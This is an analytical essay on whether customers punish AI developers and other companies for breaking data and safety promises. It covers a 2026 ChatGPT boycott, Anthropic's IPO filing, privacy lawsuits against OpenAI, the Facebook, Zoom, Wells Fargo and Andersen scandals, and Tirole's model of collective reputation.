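Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor at the University of Maryland, gave a similar account in the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026). He said OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" just after the boycott, while Anthropic's "went way up". The study the school was announcing used data only up to December 2025, so this was McCarthy's own observation rather than a finding of the study. He thinks the publicity brought new people to AI assistants in general.

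That may be right, but users switching from ChatGPT to Claude could produce nearly the same numbers. According to Lee, ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If Claude had doubled its audience entirely by taking users from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost 1.7 per cent of its users, a loss small enough that an observer could fairly call its audience flat.

### How much of the shift the boycott caused

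Claude had made most of its climb in the American App Store before OpenAI announced the agreement, rising from 124th on 28 January to somewhere in the twenties by 22 February. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by adding a feature for importing a user's memories from another assistant. Downloads of Google's Gemini rose by 9 per cent at the time of the boycott, although Google was not involved in the dispute.

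Polls avoid some of the problems with app data because they also count people who use a browser. The research organisation Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The share who named Claude was 3.0 per cent in the first days of March, 4.4 per cent in mid-March and 4.3 per cent in early April. This suggests that Claude kept the users it gained for at least a month. But the first poll took place after the boycott began, so there is no figure from before it. Fewer than 100 people in each poll named Claude. The upward trend only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, and it would have failed if Epoch AI had corrected for testing ten services at once.

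Subscriptions matter more to a company than downloads. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4 per cent of the 40,857 who did not also pay for Claude were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 72.5 per cent of the 2,439 who paid for both. Among those who paid for both and then dropped only one, about five times as many kept Claude as kept ChatGPT.

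A boycott could explain this, but Claude may also have improved, or people who try two products may be quicker to drop one. Without figures for an earlier six months, nobody can tell whether the boycott had an effect. Even if it caused the whole difference between the groups, it would account for fewer than 200 lost subscribers out of some 43,000. It may also have led some subscribers who had never paid for Claude to leave OpenAI.

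Neither company had listed shares in February 2026, so an event study was impossible. Anthropic's shares began trading only in November, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports.

The boycott probably brought a noticeable number of people to Claude, and OpenAI probably lost a small share of its users, perhaps briefly. Conditions were about as favourable to a boycott as they could be, because everyone could read about the agreement, switching was easy, and a close competitor had just refused a similar agreement. A developer that quietly harmed outsiders would face a much lower risk of losing customers.

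### Whether the users were outsiders

It is also unclear whether the people who left ChatGPT were acting for others. Anyone killed by an autonomous weapon would probably have had no dealings with OpenAI. But the targets of mass domestic surveillance would include ordinary Americans, and OpenAI already held the private conversations of millions of them. Users who left because they feared that the government would use AI to watch them were worried about themselves.

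Others may have wanted to make a political statement, for or against a government, and would have cared less about the same agreement under a different president. None of the data separates these motives. A survey asking former users why they left, and whether they expected to be harmed themselves, would help. Until someone runs one, the boycott is weak evidence that customers will punish a developer for harming strangers.

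It does suggest that companies of different sizes face different incentives. If one in 60 ChatGPT users cared enough about outsiders to switch to Claude, OpenAI's revenue would barely change, but Claude's mobile audience would double. A small developer can therefore profit by appealing to a conscientious minority of the market leader's customers.

### From data promises to safety commitments

Developers also make safety commitments, which are statements of what they will do to prevent their models from causing serious harm. For example, a developer might promise to check before each release whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Nearly everyone who benefits from that check is not a customer. If the developer skips the check, the chatbot works just as well for customers, and they may get it sooner.

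Some safety work protects customers. A business doesn't want an AI agent to delete its files or send its contracts to a stranger, and it can often notice when that happens. Customers have good reason to pay for this kind of safety, which gives developers a commercial incentive to provide it, but that incentive doesn't extend to preventing an epidemic.

If customers treat a broken safety commitment as they seem to treat pollution, the reputational penalty in the incentive formula is close to zero, and only legal penalties deter the developer. If no law enforced a voluntary commitment, a developer that cared only about money would break it even for a small gain.

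Wehrly argues in *CEJS Fellowship Summary* that the total penalty for a pollution offence should equal the harm it does to society, so legal penalties have to be larger if reputational penalties are small. Legal penalties may not make up the difference reliably. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the environmental research, found that they varied a great deal and were hard to predict.

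If a developer breaks a safety commitment, customers might conclude that it is dishonest and doubt its promises about their data too. The British fines for weak controls on money laundering are some evidence against this, because investors did not seem to expect customers to mind that a bank had been careless about the law. But those banks had not broken their word to anyone. A developer caught lying about a safety test might lose more, especially among business customers who rely on its word in other matters. A large enough disaster might also frighten customers away from every developer.

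A small test came in February 2026, when Anthropic loosened its commitment to hold back more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In the same month, users rewarded the company for standing up to the Pentagon. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says that the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Anthropic made the change openly, so it was a revision rather than a breach. The download figures show little sign that many consumers minded, though most had probably never heard of the rule.

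### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic has long argued that safety helps it sell to businesses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in Washington that the company did not see safety "as being in conflict with having the best model", according to CIO Dive. The prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, is less reassuring to investors.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could do it "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Customers might delay buying, decide not to buy, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a national security risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in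 September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a further warning that the company's position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

The refusal that won Anthropic many consumers also put some of its business sales at risk. Whatever a company thinks of autonomous weapons, if it supplies the government it may avoid a developer that the government has blacklisted, and so punish that developer for keeping a commitment.

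These warnings describe what could happen but are little evidence of how likely it is. Lawyers put every plausible risk into a prospectus because investors find it harder to sue over a danger that the company disclosed. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a document of roughly 300. Anthropic's more cheerful claim that safety attracts customers also deserves caution, since the company was trying to sell shares.

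Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow the development of more powerful models unless the rest of the industry does too. If he is right, Anthropic's management seems to believe investors would count expensive safety measures against the company, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety pays for itself.

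Anthropic's 30-day storage rule is the clearest case of customers and outsiders having different interests. The rule was meant to catch attacks whose victims would probably be mostly outsiders, but it burdened the banks and law firms that disliked it. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, along with unpopular models and a strong competing model from OpenAI. Outsiders may lose little, because Anthropic still plans to monitor for misuse after relaxing the rule. But all the commercial pressure was to relax it, because the people it protected were not customers and did not know they needed it.

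Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and proposes a second kind of prospectus for the public. The omission is not surprising, because an IPO prospectus is meant to inform investors.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions outsiders when it explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its shareholders' financial interests against "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct". That includes people who have never used Claude. To help the company keep this balance, a trust whose members have no financial stake in it can elect most of its directors. The duty gives managers a legal defense for spending money to protect outsiders, but outsiders themselves cannot enforce it, because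 Delaware law allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to sue.

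## What happened to companies that deceived their customers

If companies lose few customers when they harm outsiders, the reputational argument depends on what happens when they deceive the customers themselves. In four well-documented cases, Facebook and Zoom grew quickly afterwards, the bank Wells Fargo stagnated, and the auditor Arthur Andersen collapsed within a year.

### Facebook

Facebook let users restrict their posts and profile details to friends. In 2011 the FTC charged that this was misleading, because apps that a user's friends had installed could collect the information too. Facebook settled without paying a fine. The order, which became final in August 2012, barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy settings and required outside audits of its privacy practices for 20 years.

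Facebook continued to let apps collect data about their users' friends. About 300,000 people installed a personality quiz made by Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, which gave him data on up to 87 million people. He broke Facebook's rules for app developers by passing the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, but Facebook's settings had allowed him to collect it.

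The Guardian reported on the data in December 2015, but the report had little effect. In March 2018 The Observer and The New York Times published the account of a former Cambridge Analytica employee, and Facebook's shares fell by about 18 per cent in less than two weeks. The shares had recovered by 10 May.

In a Pew Research Center survey that summer, 26 per cent of American adults who used Facebook said they had deleted its app from their phones in the past year, and 42 per cent said they had taken a break of several weeks or more. Pew did not ask whether Cambridge Analytica was the reason. By Facebook's own count, its daily users still rose from 1.40 billion at the end of 2017 to 1.52 billion a year later and 1.66 billion the year after that.

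Facebook had not deceived its advertisers, who supply nearly all of its revenue, and most of them stayed. Its revenue rose from $40.7 billion in 2017 to $70.7 billion in 2019.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, for violating the 2012 order. It also paid the securities regulator $100 million for telling investors that misuse of data was only a possibility when it knew of a real case, and later settled with users for $725 million. Its shares rose on the day newspapers reported the $5 billion figure. Facebook had already warned investors to expect a penalty of up to that size, so investors may have been relieved that it was no larger.

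Facebook might have grown faster without the scandal. In July 2018 its shares fell by 19 per cent in a day after it warned that growth would slow, partly because it was giving users more choice about privacy. But nobody can say how much of the slowdown came from lost trust, since a company of that size would have slowed anyway.

### Zoom

From at least 2016, Zoom told customers that its video meetings had end-to-end encryption, which means that only the participants' devices hold the keys, so the company carrying the call cannot listen. The claim was false because Zoom had the keys to most meetings and could have listened to them, though there is no sign that it did.

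The Intercept exposed Zoom's claim of end-to-end encryption as false on 31 March 2020, after a Zoom spokesman confirmed that such encryption was not possible for its video meetings. The timing was very good for Zoom, because the pandemic had closed offices and schools. Daily participants in its meetings had risen from 10 million in December to 200 million in March, and they reached 300 million in April.

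Some organisations, including SpaceX and New York City's schools, banned Zoom, although the schools were also worried about strangers breaking into lessons and allowed it again in May. But far more started using it. Zoom had 81,900 customers with more than ten employees in January 2020 and 467,100 a year later. Its annual revenue rose from $623 million to $2.65 billion, and then to $4.1 billion.

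The FTC's November 2020 settlement with Zoom required a security programme with outside assessments, but no payment. Zoom paid $85 million, about 2 per cent of a year's revenue, to settle a class action that also covered other privacy complaints.

Zoom's customers may have cared about being deceived but stayed because most of them needed to hold meetings that month and Zoom moved fast to repair the damage. The company apologised within a day, stopped work on new features for 90 days to concentrate on security and privacy, and introduced real end-to-end encryption in October.

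In a smaller episode in August 2023, people noticed that Zoom's new terms seemed to allow it to train AI on their calls. Within a week, Zoom rewrote the terms to say that it did not use customers' audio, video or chats to train AI. Its response suggests that it did not assume its customers would stay. Zoom had nearly stopped growing by then, so new customers would no longer have made up for the ones it lost.

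### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo set its branch staff very high sales targets, and thousands of them met the targets by opening accounts and credit cards that customers had not asked for. Customers took for granted that the bank wouldn't do this, so no privacy policy had to rule it out. The case also resembles a broken data-use promise, because staff opened the accounts with personal information that customers had supplied for other purposes. The bank later admitted to prosecutors that it had misused this information.

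The Los Angeles Times described the sales pressure on Wells Fargo staff in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015. Most customers heard of it only in September 2016, when the city and two federal regulators announced penalties of $185 million, about three days' profit for the bank. Wells Fargo said it had fired some 5,300 employees over the previous five years. It first estimated about two million unauthorised accounts, and later raised this to as many as 3.5 million.

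Most existing customers stayed, but far fewer new ones joined. In October 2016, customers closed only about 3 per cent more accounts than a year earlier, but people opened 44 per cent fewer current accounts and applications for credit cards fell by half. In December, account openings were still down 40 per cent.

These figures exaggerate the loss of trust, because the bank had abolished its sales targets at the start of October and cut back its marketing, and some of the accounts it had opened in 2015 were fake. If a tenth of those accounts were fake, real openings fell by 38 per cent. A fall that large still probably means that many people chose another bank.

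Wells Fargo's customer deposits grew slightly, from $1.22 trillion at the end of 2015 to $1.32 trillion at the end of 2019, while its annual profit fell from $22.9 billion to $19.5 billion. Regulators probably caused more of the fall in profit than customers did. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve forbade the bank to grow beyond its size at the end of 2017, and it did not lift the limit until June 2025. The bank also paid $3 billion to federal authorities in 2020, $480 million to shareholders and $142 million to customers.

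Unusually, a senior manager paid too. A regulator banned John Stumpf, the former chief executive, from banking, and he agreed to pay $17.5 million.

### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees and revenue of $9.3 billion in 2001. A company pays an auditor to check its accounts independently and tell investors that it has done so. The audit has value only if investors believe the auditor.

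Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over several years, and in December it went bankrupt. On 10 January 2002 Andersen disclosed that its employees had destroyed documents about Enron.

Large clients, including Merck, Delta Air Lines and FedEx, began to leave. The US Justice Department announced criminal charges in March, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June. At the end of August Andersen stopped auditing listed companies. It had once audited about 2,300 of them in the United States. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. The court had fined Andersen only $500,000, although the firm also paid much more to investors who sued.

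Lost trust was not the only reason clients left Andersen. The securities regulator does not normally let a convicted firm audit listed companies, so after the charges even a client that trusted Andersen had to find another auditor in case the firm was convicted. Some of the biggest clients had left before the charges, but they may have expected them.

Economists have tried to separate these causes using the share prices of Andersen's other clients. Chaney and Philipich found that these fell about 2 per cent more than the market explained in the three days after Andersen admitted the shredding, and concluded that investors had started to doubt all its audits. Nelson, Price and Rountree replied that Andersen had many clients in energy and other industries that had their own bad news that week. If they are right, investors doubted Andersen's other audits less than its clients' departure suggests.

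The prospect of ruin did not keep Andersen careful. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, less than 1 per cent of the firm's revenue, so no sensible owner of the whole firm would have risked its reputation to keep that one client. But Enron was an enormous client for the Houston partners who handled it, and they received a large share of the gain from keeping it while owning only a small share of the firm. The head of an AI training team who would earn a bonus from breaking a data promise has a similar incentive.

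### Why the outcomes differed

| Company | Was it easy to leave? | Were there close substitutes? | Who were the customers? | Was trust the product? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | No | Few | Individuals used it, advertisers paid | No | Revenue rose 74% in two years |
| Zoom | Yes | Yes | Both individuals and businesses | No | Revenue rose more than sixfold in two years |
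| Wells Fargo | Somewhat hard | Yes | Mostly individuals | Partly | Profit fell 15% in four years |
| Arthur Andersen | Yes, with some expense | Yes, four large rivals | Businesses | Yes | It closed its audit business within nine months of Enron's bankruptcy |

How easily customers could leave explains part of this. A Facebook user who left lost touch with friends who stayed, and Facebook owned two of the obvious alternatives, Instagram and WhatsApp. Customers leaving Wells Fargo had to move their salary deposits and bill payments to another bank, which helps explain why few existing customers left while many prospective ones chose other banks.

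But Zoom's customers could have switched to Microsoft or Google in an afternoon. They had chosen Zoom because it was simple and worked well, and the Intercept's article didn't change that. People who used it to chat with colleagues or teach a class lost very little on learning that Zoom held the encryption keys. Andersen's audits, however, lost their value to clients once investors doubted its opinions, even though most clients had no reason to feel cheated themselves.

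Unlike people who still use Facebook, business customers also have to justify their choices to others. An audit committee that kept Andersen in the spring of 2002 would have had to explain that decision to its shareholders.

Four companies are too few to show which factor mattered most, and Andersen differs from the others in several ways at once, including the criminal charges. Any explanation I drew from the table would be a guess, but the cases do show that customers don't always leave when leaving is easy.

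Three of the companies, Facebook, Wells Fargo and Andersen, had been in trouble before, and few customers had reacted. Andersen paid a $7 million penalty in June 2001 over false audit reports for Waste Management, and its clients stayed. The incentive formula treats discovery as a single event, but a regulator or a newspaper may discover a breach years before most customers take notice.

### Which of these companies an AI developer resembles

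A consumer chatbot most resembles Facebook. Its users are individuals who tell it private things, many of them pay nothing, and the service works just as well after a breach as before. Like Facebook, ChatGPT now carries advertising. OpenAI says that it doesn't share conversations with advertisers, but the more a chatbot earns from advertising, the smaller the share of its revenue that comes from the people whose data it holds. The main difference is that a chatbot's users can leave without losing touch with their friends, though Zoom's experience suggests that this may not lead many of them to leave.

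Most customers of a business AI supplier are more like Zoom's customers, and a minority are more like Andersen's. A retailer that uses a model to write product descriptions is buying what the model can do, and might well stay if the supplier apologized and fixed the problem. A law firm has to assure its own clients that their documents are safe. If it can no longer do that honestly, the supplier is of little use to it, however good the model is. Banks and hospitals are in a similar position.

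Even so, a developer would probably not collapse as Andersen did. Its customers would still want a capable model, and no rule would force them all to leave at once. The developer would be most at risk if it sold mainly to customers with secrets to protect and a rival's model was about as good.

The incentive to commit a breach depends heavily on how many customers leave afterwards. In the first example for the incentive formula, if no customers leave, as was nearly the case with Facebook, a breach is profitable when it brings in more than $0.06 billion. If all of them leave, as Andersen's did, it has to bring in more than $2.46 billion.

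### Contractors reading ChatGPT conversations

Two sets of claims from late 2026 accuse OpenAI of misusing its own users' data. Neither is proven.

On 14 September, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies. The reviewers do not see usernames, but according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live.

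That month two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were. They say "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before reviewers see a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. It describes its filter in much the same way. When Cox asked where the company told users that people might read their chats, OpenAI did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article appeared, as Constantin reports.

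The help page gives OpenAI considerable support. On it, OpenAI says that staff and "trusted service providers" may access content for several purposes, including to improve models, unless the user has opted out. It also advises people not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. The wording about access was on the page by June 2026, so OpenAI did not add it in response to the article.

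By the tests that apply to the other companies, this looks more like a poorly publicised practice than a broken promise. It would be a breach if reviewers had rated the chats of people who had opted out, or if OpenAI had contradicted the help page in what it told users elsewhere. Users may also argue that disclosing the practice on a help page is not enough. The FTC's staff consider that leaving out an important fact can be deceptive, and a typical user would probably want to know that a contractor might read her question about a rash. A careless reader could also underestimate the scale of the review, because the page mentions "a limited number of authorized OpenAI personnel" before the service providers.

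OpenAI has relied on written consent before. In July, it asked a judge to dismiss a different user's claim that it had disclosed her queries to Meta and Google, arguing that she had accepted its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). The same defence might work against the new claim, but it may be less effective in Europe. As Constantin points out, the EU's highest court has held that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them.

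Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it uses reviewers, as OpenAI does. According to Constantin, Anthropic has chats reviewed for users who have switched the setting on and says it removes account identifiers first, while Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Google's notice is the easiest of the three to defend because users see it in the product.

### Children's data

The second set of claims concerns children. On 13 October a mother in Hawaii sued OpenAI on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son. She alleges that the company collected their personal information and used it to train its models without valid parental consent. *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the girl at first asked about dinner and homework, then shared selfies because she was worried about acne.

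OpenAI's terms bar children under 13 and require a parent's permission for anyone under 18, but the complaint says that OpenAI does not check. *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the complaint's allegation that a child need only give a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue". The complaint also describes a child under 13 who told the chatbot her age and was able to keep using it (Arntz, 2026, *OpenAI sued over children safety and data use*).

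The complaint relies on a California law under which a child's statement that a parent has agreed does not count as consent, and on another that makes certain contracts with children void. If OpenAI's terms are void, so is their arbitration clause. Such clauses have kept many consumers out of court. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint describes the case as the first attempt to have California's courts apply these laws to an AI company.

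The family want a share of OpenAI, or its value in cash, in proportion to the data each child supplied. They argue that someone who steals grapes and makes wine should pay for the wine. The complaint values OpenAI at over $1 trillion. If a court accepted that figure and attributed a thousandth of it to children's data, the award would be over $1 billion. Amazon paid $25 million in 2023 to settle claims that it had unlawfully kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant. An award based on the company's value would deter misuse far better, but courts have little experience of estimating what one group's data is worth to a model, and the plaintiffs may get nothing.

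The eight states that sued OpenAI the next day over ChatGPT's safety also accuse it of using children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to identify which users are children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

Arntz reports that OpenAI disputes the family's claims, calls their lawsuit "misguided" and points to its protections for younger users. The company also rejects the states' allegations. In August it had released ChatGPT for Teens, which has parental controls and other safeguards. According to Maxwell, OpenAI has also argued that such lawsuits could push teenagers towards services with fewer protections.

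The family's dispute with OpenAI is about whether a child can agree to have their conversations used for training. OpenAI says openly that ChatGPT trains on conversations unless the user opts out, so the family could win without showing that it broke a data-use promise. Their case is closer to a shop selling something to an underage customer than to Zoom's false claim. The states' claim that OpenAI misled parents is more like the older cases, but it mostly concerns safety.

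### Breaches that nobody discovered

All four of the older cases became public, so they are a poor sample of broken promises. A company deciding whether to cheat also has to consider the breaches that nobody found.

These deceptions also took years to come to light. Zoom made its false claim for about four years, Wells Fargo's staff opened unauthorised accounts for more than a decade, and it took five years for a newspaper to report what OkCupid had done with its users' photos. ChatGPT has been available only since November 2022, so even a spotless record would be weaker evidence of honesty than the same record at an old bank.

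The sample is also skewed towards famous cases. Writers on trust often cite Andersen because it collapsed, while hardly anyone writes about an accounting firm that settled a complaint and stayed in business. The average reputational penalties found in event studies are a better guide to a typical case, and they are much closer to Wells Fargo's experience than to Andersen's.

There is also a less obvious bias in the other direction. Companies that would be ruined by a breach of trust have the most reason to avoid one, so they should appear less often among the offenders. Most large auditors have not collapsed as Andersen did, possibly because their partners remember it. If so, the known cases mostly involve companies that had little to fear from their customers, and they understate how well reputation deters deception where customers would leave.

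### Deceived customers compared with authors and publishers

Companies' legal payouts are not proportional to the seriousness of their deception. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion although it had promised them nothing, while Zoom paid $85 million after telling its own customers something false for years. The authors could rely on copyright law, which sets a minimum payment for each book, but Zoom's customers had nothing comparable.

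Customer losses are linked a little more closely to deception. Wells Fargo and Andersen clearly lost business, whereas there is no good evidence that the copyright disputes drove customers away. But Facebook and Zoom also deceived people, and any customers they lost are hard to find in their financial accounts. Deceiving customers might therefore cost a developer that sells mostly to consumers less than copying books would. The figures below for Facebook and Wells Fargo are totals of their main penalties and settlements. No court has decided the disputes in the last three rows.

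| Case | Who was harmed | Was there a promise? | Were the facts hidden? | Legal cost | Loss of customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Users | Yes | Partly | About $5.8 billion | Little visible |
| Zoom | Individuals and organisations | Yes | Yes | $85 million | Little visible |
| Wells Fargo | Account holders | Yes, though unwritten | Yes | About $3.8 billion, and a limit on growth for seven years | Many fewer new customers, few departures |
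| Arthur Andersen | Investors who relied on its audits | Yes | Employees destroyed documents | A small fine, later overturned, and settlements with investors | All its listed audit clients |
| Anthropic and authors | Authors and publishers | No | Yes, until the lawsuit | $1.5 billion | No good evidence of any |
| OpenAI and newspapers | Publishers, allegedly | No | Disputed | Undecided | No good evidence of any |
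| OpenAI's contractors | Users, allegedly | Disputed | Disputed, since a help page mentioned reviewers | Undecided | Not yet known |
| OpenAI and children's data | Children, allegedly | Not the main issue | Training was disclosed, but consent is disputed | Undecided | Not yet known |

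## Whether one company's breach damages the others

When Arthur Andersen collapsed in disgrace, the other large auditors gained its clients. But news of a breach can make customers doubt companies that have done nothing wrong. An honest developer then loses trust because of another company's dishonesty, and it may see less reason to be honest.

### How a group can lose its reputation for good

The best-known theory of this is Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). His earlier version, a 1993 working paper, sets out the model in detail. Tirole was thinking mainly of corrupt officials, but the same reasoning applies to companies that handle customers' data.

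Each year, a company meets a new customer, who either trusts it with something valuable, such as confidential documents, or gives it only harmless work. Some companies are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists, who do whatever is most profitable. The customer sometimes hears that a company has cheated before, but often she doesn't, so a clean record might mean that the company is honest or that nobody has caught it. To judge which is more likely, she has to consider how companies in general behave.

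Suppose that out of 100 companies, 20 are always honest, 10 always cheat and 70 are opportunists. Each year, one in ten closes and a new one takes its place. A customer has a 50 per cent chance of hearing about a company's past cheating. She loses four times as much when a company abuses her trust as she gains when it doesn't, so she trusts companies with clean records only if more than 80 per cent of them are honest.

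If the opportunists behave honestly, 94 per cent of the companies with clean records are honest, and customers trust them. If the opportunists cheat, only 31 per cent are honest, and customers trust nobody. An honest company then gets no more business than a dishonest one, so the opportunists have no reason to stop cheating. Either situation can persist with the same companies and customers.

Whether an opportunist stays honest depends on the yearly gain from cheating (*G*), the yearly value of being trusted (*V*), the chance that a customer hears about past cheating (*x*), and the discount factor (*δ*). In a simple version of the model, where *x* does not depend on how often the company has cheated, honesty pays if customers trust clean records and

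*G* < *δxV*.

Suppose cheating brings in $2 million a year, trust is worth $10 million a year, and *δ* is 0.8. A trusted company that started to cheat and never stopped would gain $10 million and lose $20 million in today's money, so it stays honest.

Suppose that for one year the temptation is so great that all the opportunists cheat. Conditions then return to normal, but those companies now have bad records and little left to protect, so they keep cheating. New companies start with clean records, but customers can't tell them from old companies whose cheating they haven't heard about. Even if every newcomer were honest, the share of honest companies among those whose records look clean would not get back above 80 per cent until the eleventh year.

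A newcomer would therefore have to be honest for ten years before anyone trusted it. Cheating would still gain it $10 million, and the business it would lose is now so far in the future that it is worth only $2.7 million today. The newcomer therefore cheats, the group's record never improves, and the next newcomers face the same choice. Tirole describes such newcomers as suffering from the "original sin" of their elders.

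A brief crackdown doesn't help, because cheating becomes profitable again before customers regain their trust. In this example, the authorities would have to prevent cheating for at least six years before honesty could be profitable. Tirole presents the result as an illustration and does not claim that reputations are always easier to destroy than to rebuild.

### Why a few famous companies are different

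The scandal in Tirole's model involves every opportunist at once. If only one of five AI developers breaks a promise, the other four still have the records they had before. The model is therefore better at explaining why distrust would last after industry-wide misconduct than why it would spread from a single offender.

The model also assumes that customers can't tell new companies from old ones. But anyone can find out when an AI developer was founded, so a new one should not inherit blame for a scandal that happened before it existed. Customers may still suspect that any AI developer would do the same.

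The companies in Tirole's model are also too small to affect the group's reputation. In the five-company example, each company owned a fifth of the $10 billion of trust. A company that owned 60 per cent would lose $6 billion by destroying that trust, so it would not commit a breach that gained it $3 billion. A company with 5 per cent would lose only $0.5 billion, so it would. Market leaders therefore have some reason to protect the industry's reputation, while small developers have more reason to exploit it.

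A second version of the model in Tirole's paper fits AI developers better. In this version, the group is one company and its members are its employees. Customers see only the company's average quality, while managers sometimes catch employees doing bad work and dismiss them. Jobs at a company with a good reputation pay better, so its employees are more afraid of losing them. Employees at a company with a bad reputation have less to lose and behave worse, which keeps its reputation bad. Tirole suggests that after a period of lax management, a company might recover only by replacing its whole workforce.

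This gives customers a reason to stay wary of a developer that has broken a promise, even after it apologises. However, the model assumes that dismissed workers do not find jobs at similar companies. AI researchers often can find such jobs, so the threat of dismissal may be weak at every developer, whatever its reputation.

### Carmakers, dairies and investment advisers

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted nearly half a million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests. Using a model of which cars Americans buy, the economist Rüdiger Bachmann and four co-authors estimated that the news cost the other German makes, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, roughly 100,000 American sales worth several billion dollars. Some buyers who turned away from Volkswagen chose another German car, but this made up for only part of the damage.

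The buyers were not entirely unfair, because companies in the same industry sometimes do behave alike. In 2020 Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it had also cheated on emissions.

The effect was larger among Chinese dairy companies. In 2008, Chinese authorities found that many of them had sold milk products containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes watered-down milk seem richer in protein. Hundreds of thousands of babies fell ill. *Collective Reputation in Trade* (Bai, Gazze and Wang, 2019) combined export records with government inspection results. Compared with the trend in Chinese industry generally, the export revenue of contaminated companies fell by 84 per cent. The fall for companies without contamination was 64 per cent as large.

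Companies that passed the official inspections did no better than uninspected ones. Bai and colleagues found that the spillover was smaller in countries where people knew more about which companies were involved. Chinese news reports usually listed all the contaminated companies, while foreign ones usually did not, so many foreign buyers could not have told which companies were innocent. New companies suffered more than established ones.

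The third case most resembles a data-use promise, because clients of an investment adviser, like customers of an AI developer, hand over something valuable and cannot easily see what happens to it. Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light in December 2008. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) used court documents to locate 10,276 of his victims. It then compared advisers whose clients lived near many victims with advisers whose clients lived near few, before and after the news.

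Where the number of Madoff's victims per resident was one standard deviation higher, advisers lost an extra 4.9 per cent of the money they managed. Across the country, this adds up to about $363 billion. The victims' own losses could explain less than 5 per cent of the withdrawals, so most of the money must have belonged to people Madoff had not defrauded. Advisers with clients in the more affected areas were over 40 per cent more likely to close.

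The fraud came out during a financial crisis, which could also have led people to withdraw money. Gurun and colleagues accounted for this by comparing advisers based in the same county whose clients lived in different states, and by controlling for local house prices. They also matched exposed advisers with similar ones elsewhere and got much the same result. The $363 billion is still an extrapolation, and their other estimates range from $318 billion to $430 billion.

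Advisers who helped clients plan their finances lost hardly any money to the scandal. Gurun and colleagues think this is because these advisers get to know their clients and earn their trust. But clients did not clearly favour advisers who left their money with an independent custodian, even though theft is much harder when the adviser cannot move the money. If AI customers behave the same way, a friendly account manager may protect a developer's sales better than a technical safeguard.

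### How long distrust lasts

Gurun and colleagues found no sign that clients had returned to the affected advisers within four years. By contrast, Volkswagen's American business had largely recovered by 2017, after regulators made it buy back or repair its cars. Car buyers could see that regulators had dealt with the problem, but advisers' clients still had little way to know whether someone else was running a fraud like Madoff's.

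Vaccination is another service that people find hard to judge from experience. While looking for Osama bin Laden in 2011, the CIA ran a fake vaccination campaign in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad, hoping to get DNA from children in his compound. The Guardian exposed the campaign that July. The Pakistani Taliban had long accused vaccinators of trying to sterilise Muslim girls and of spying, and the campaign gave them a real example of spying.

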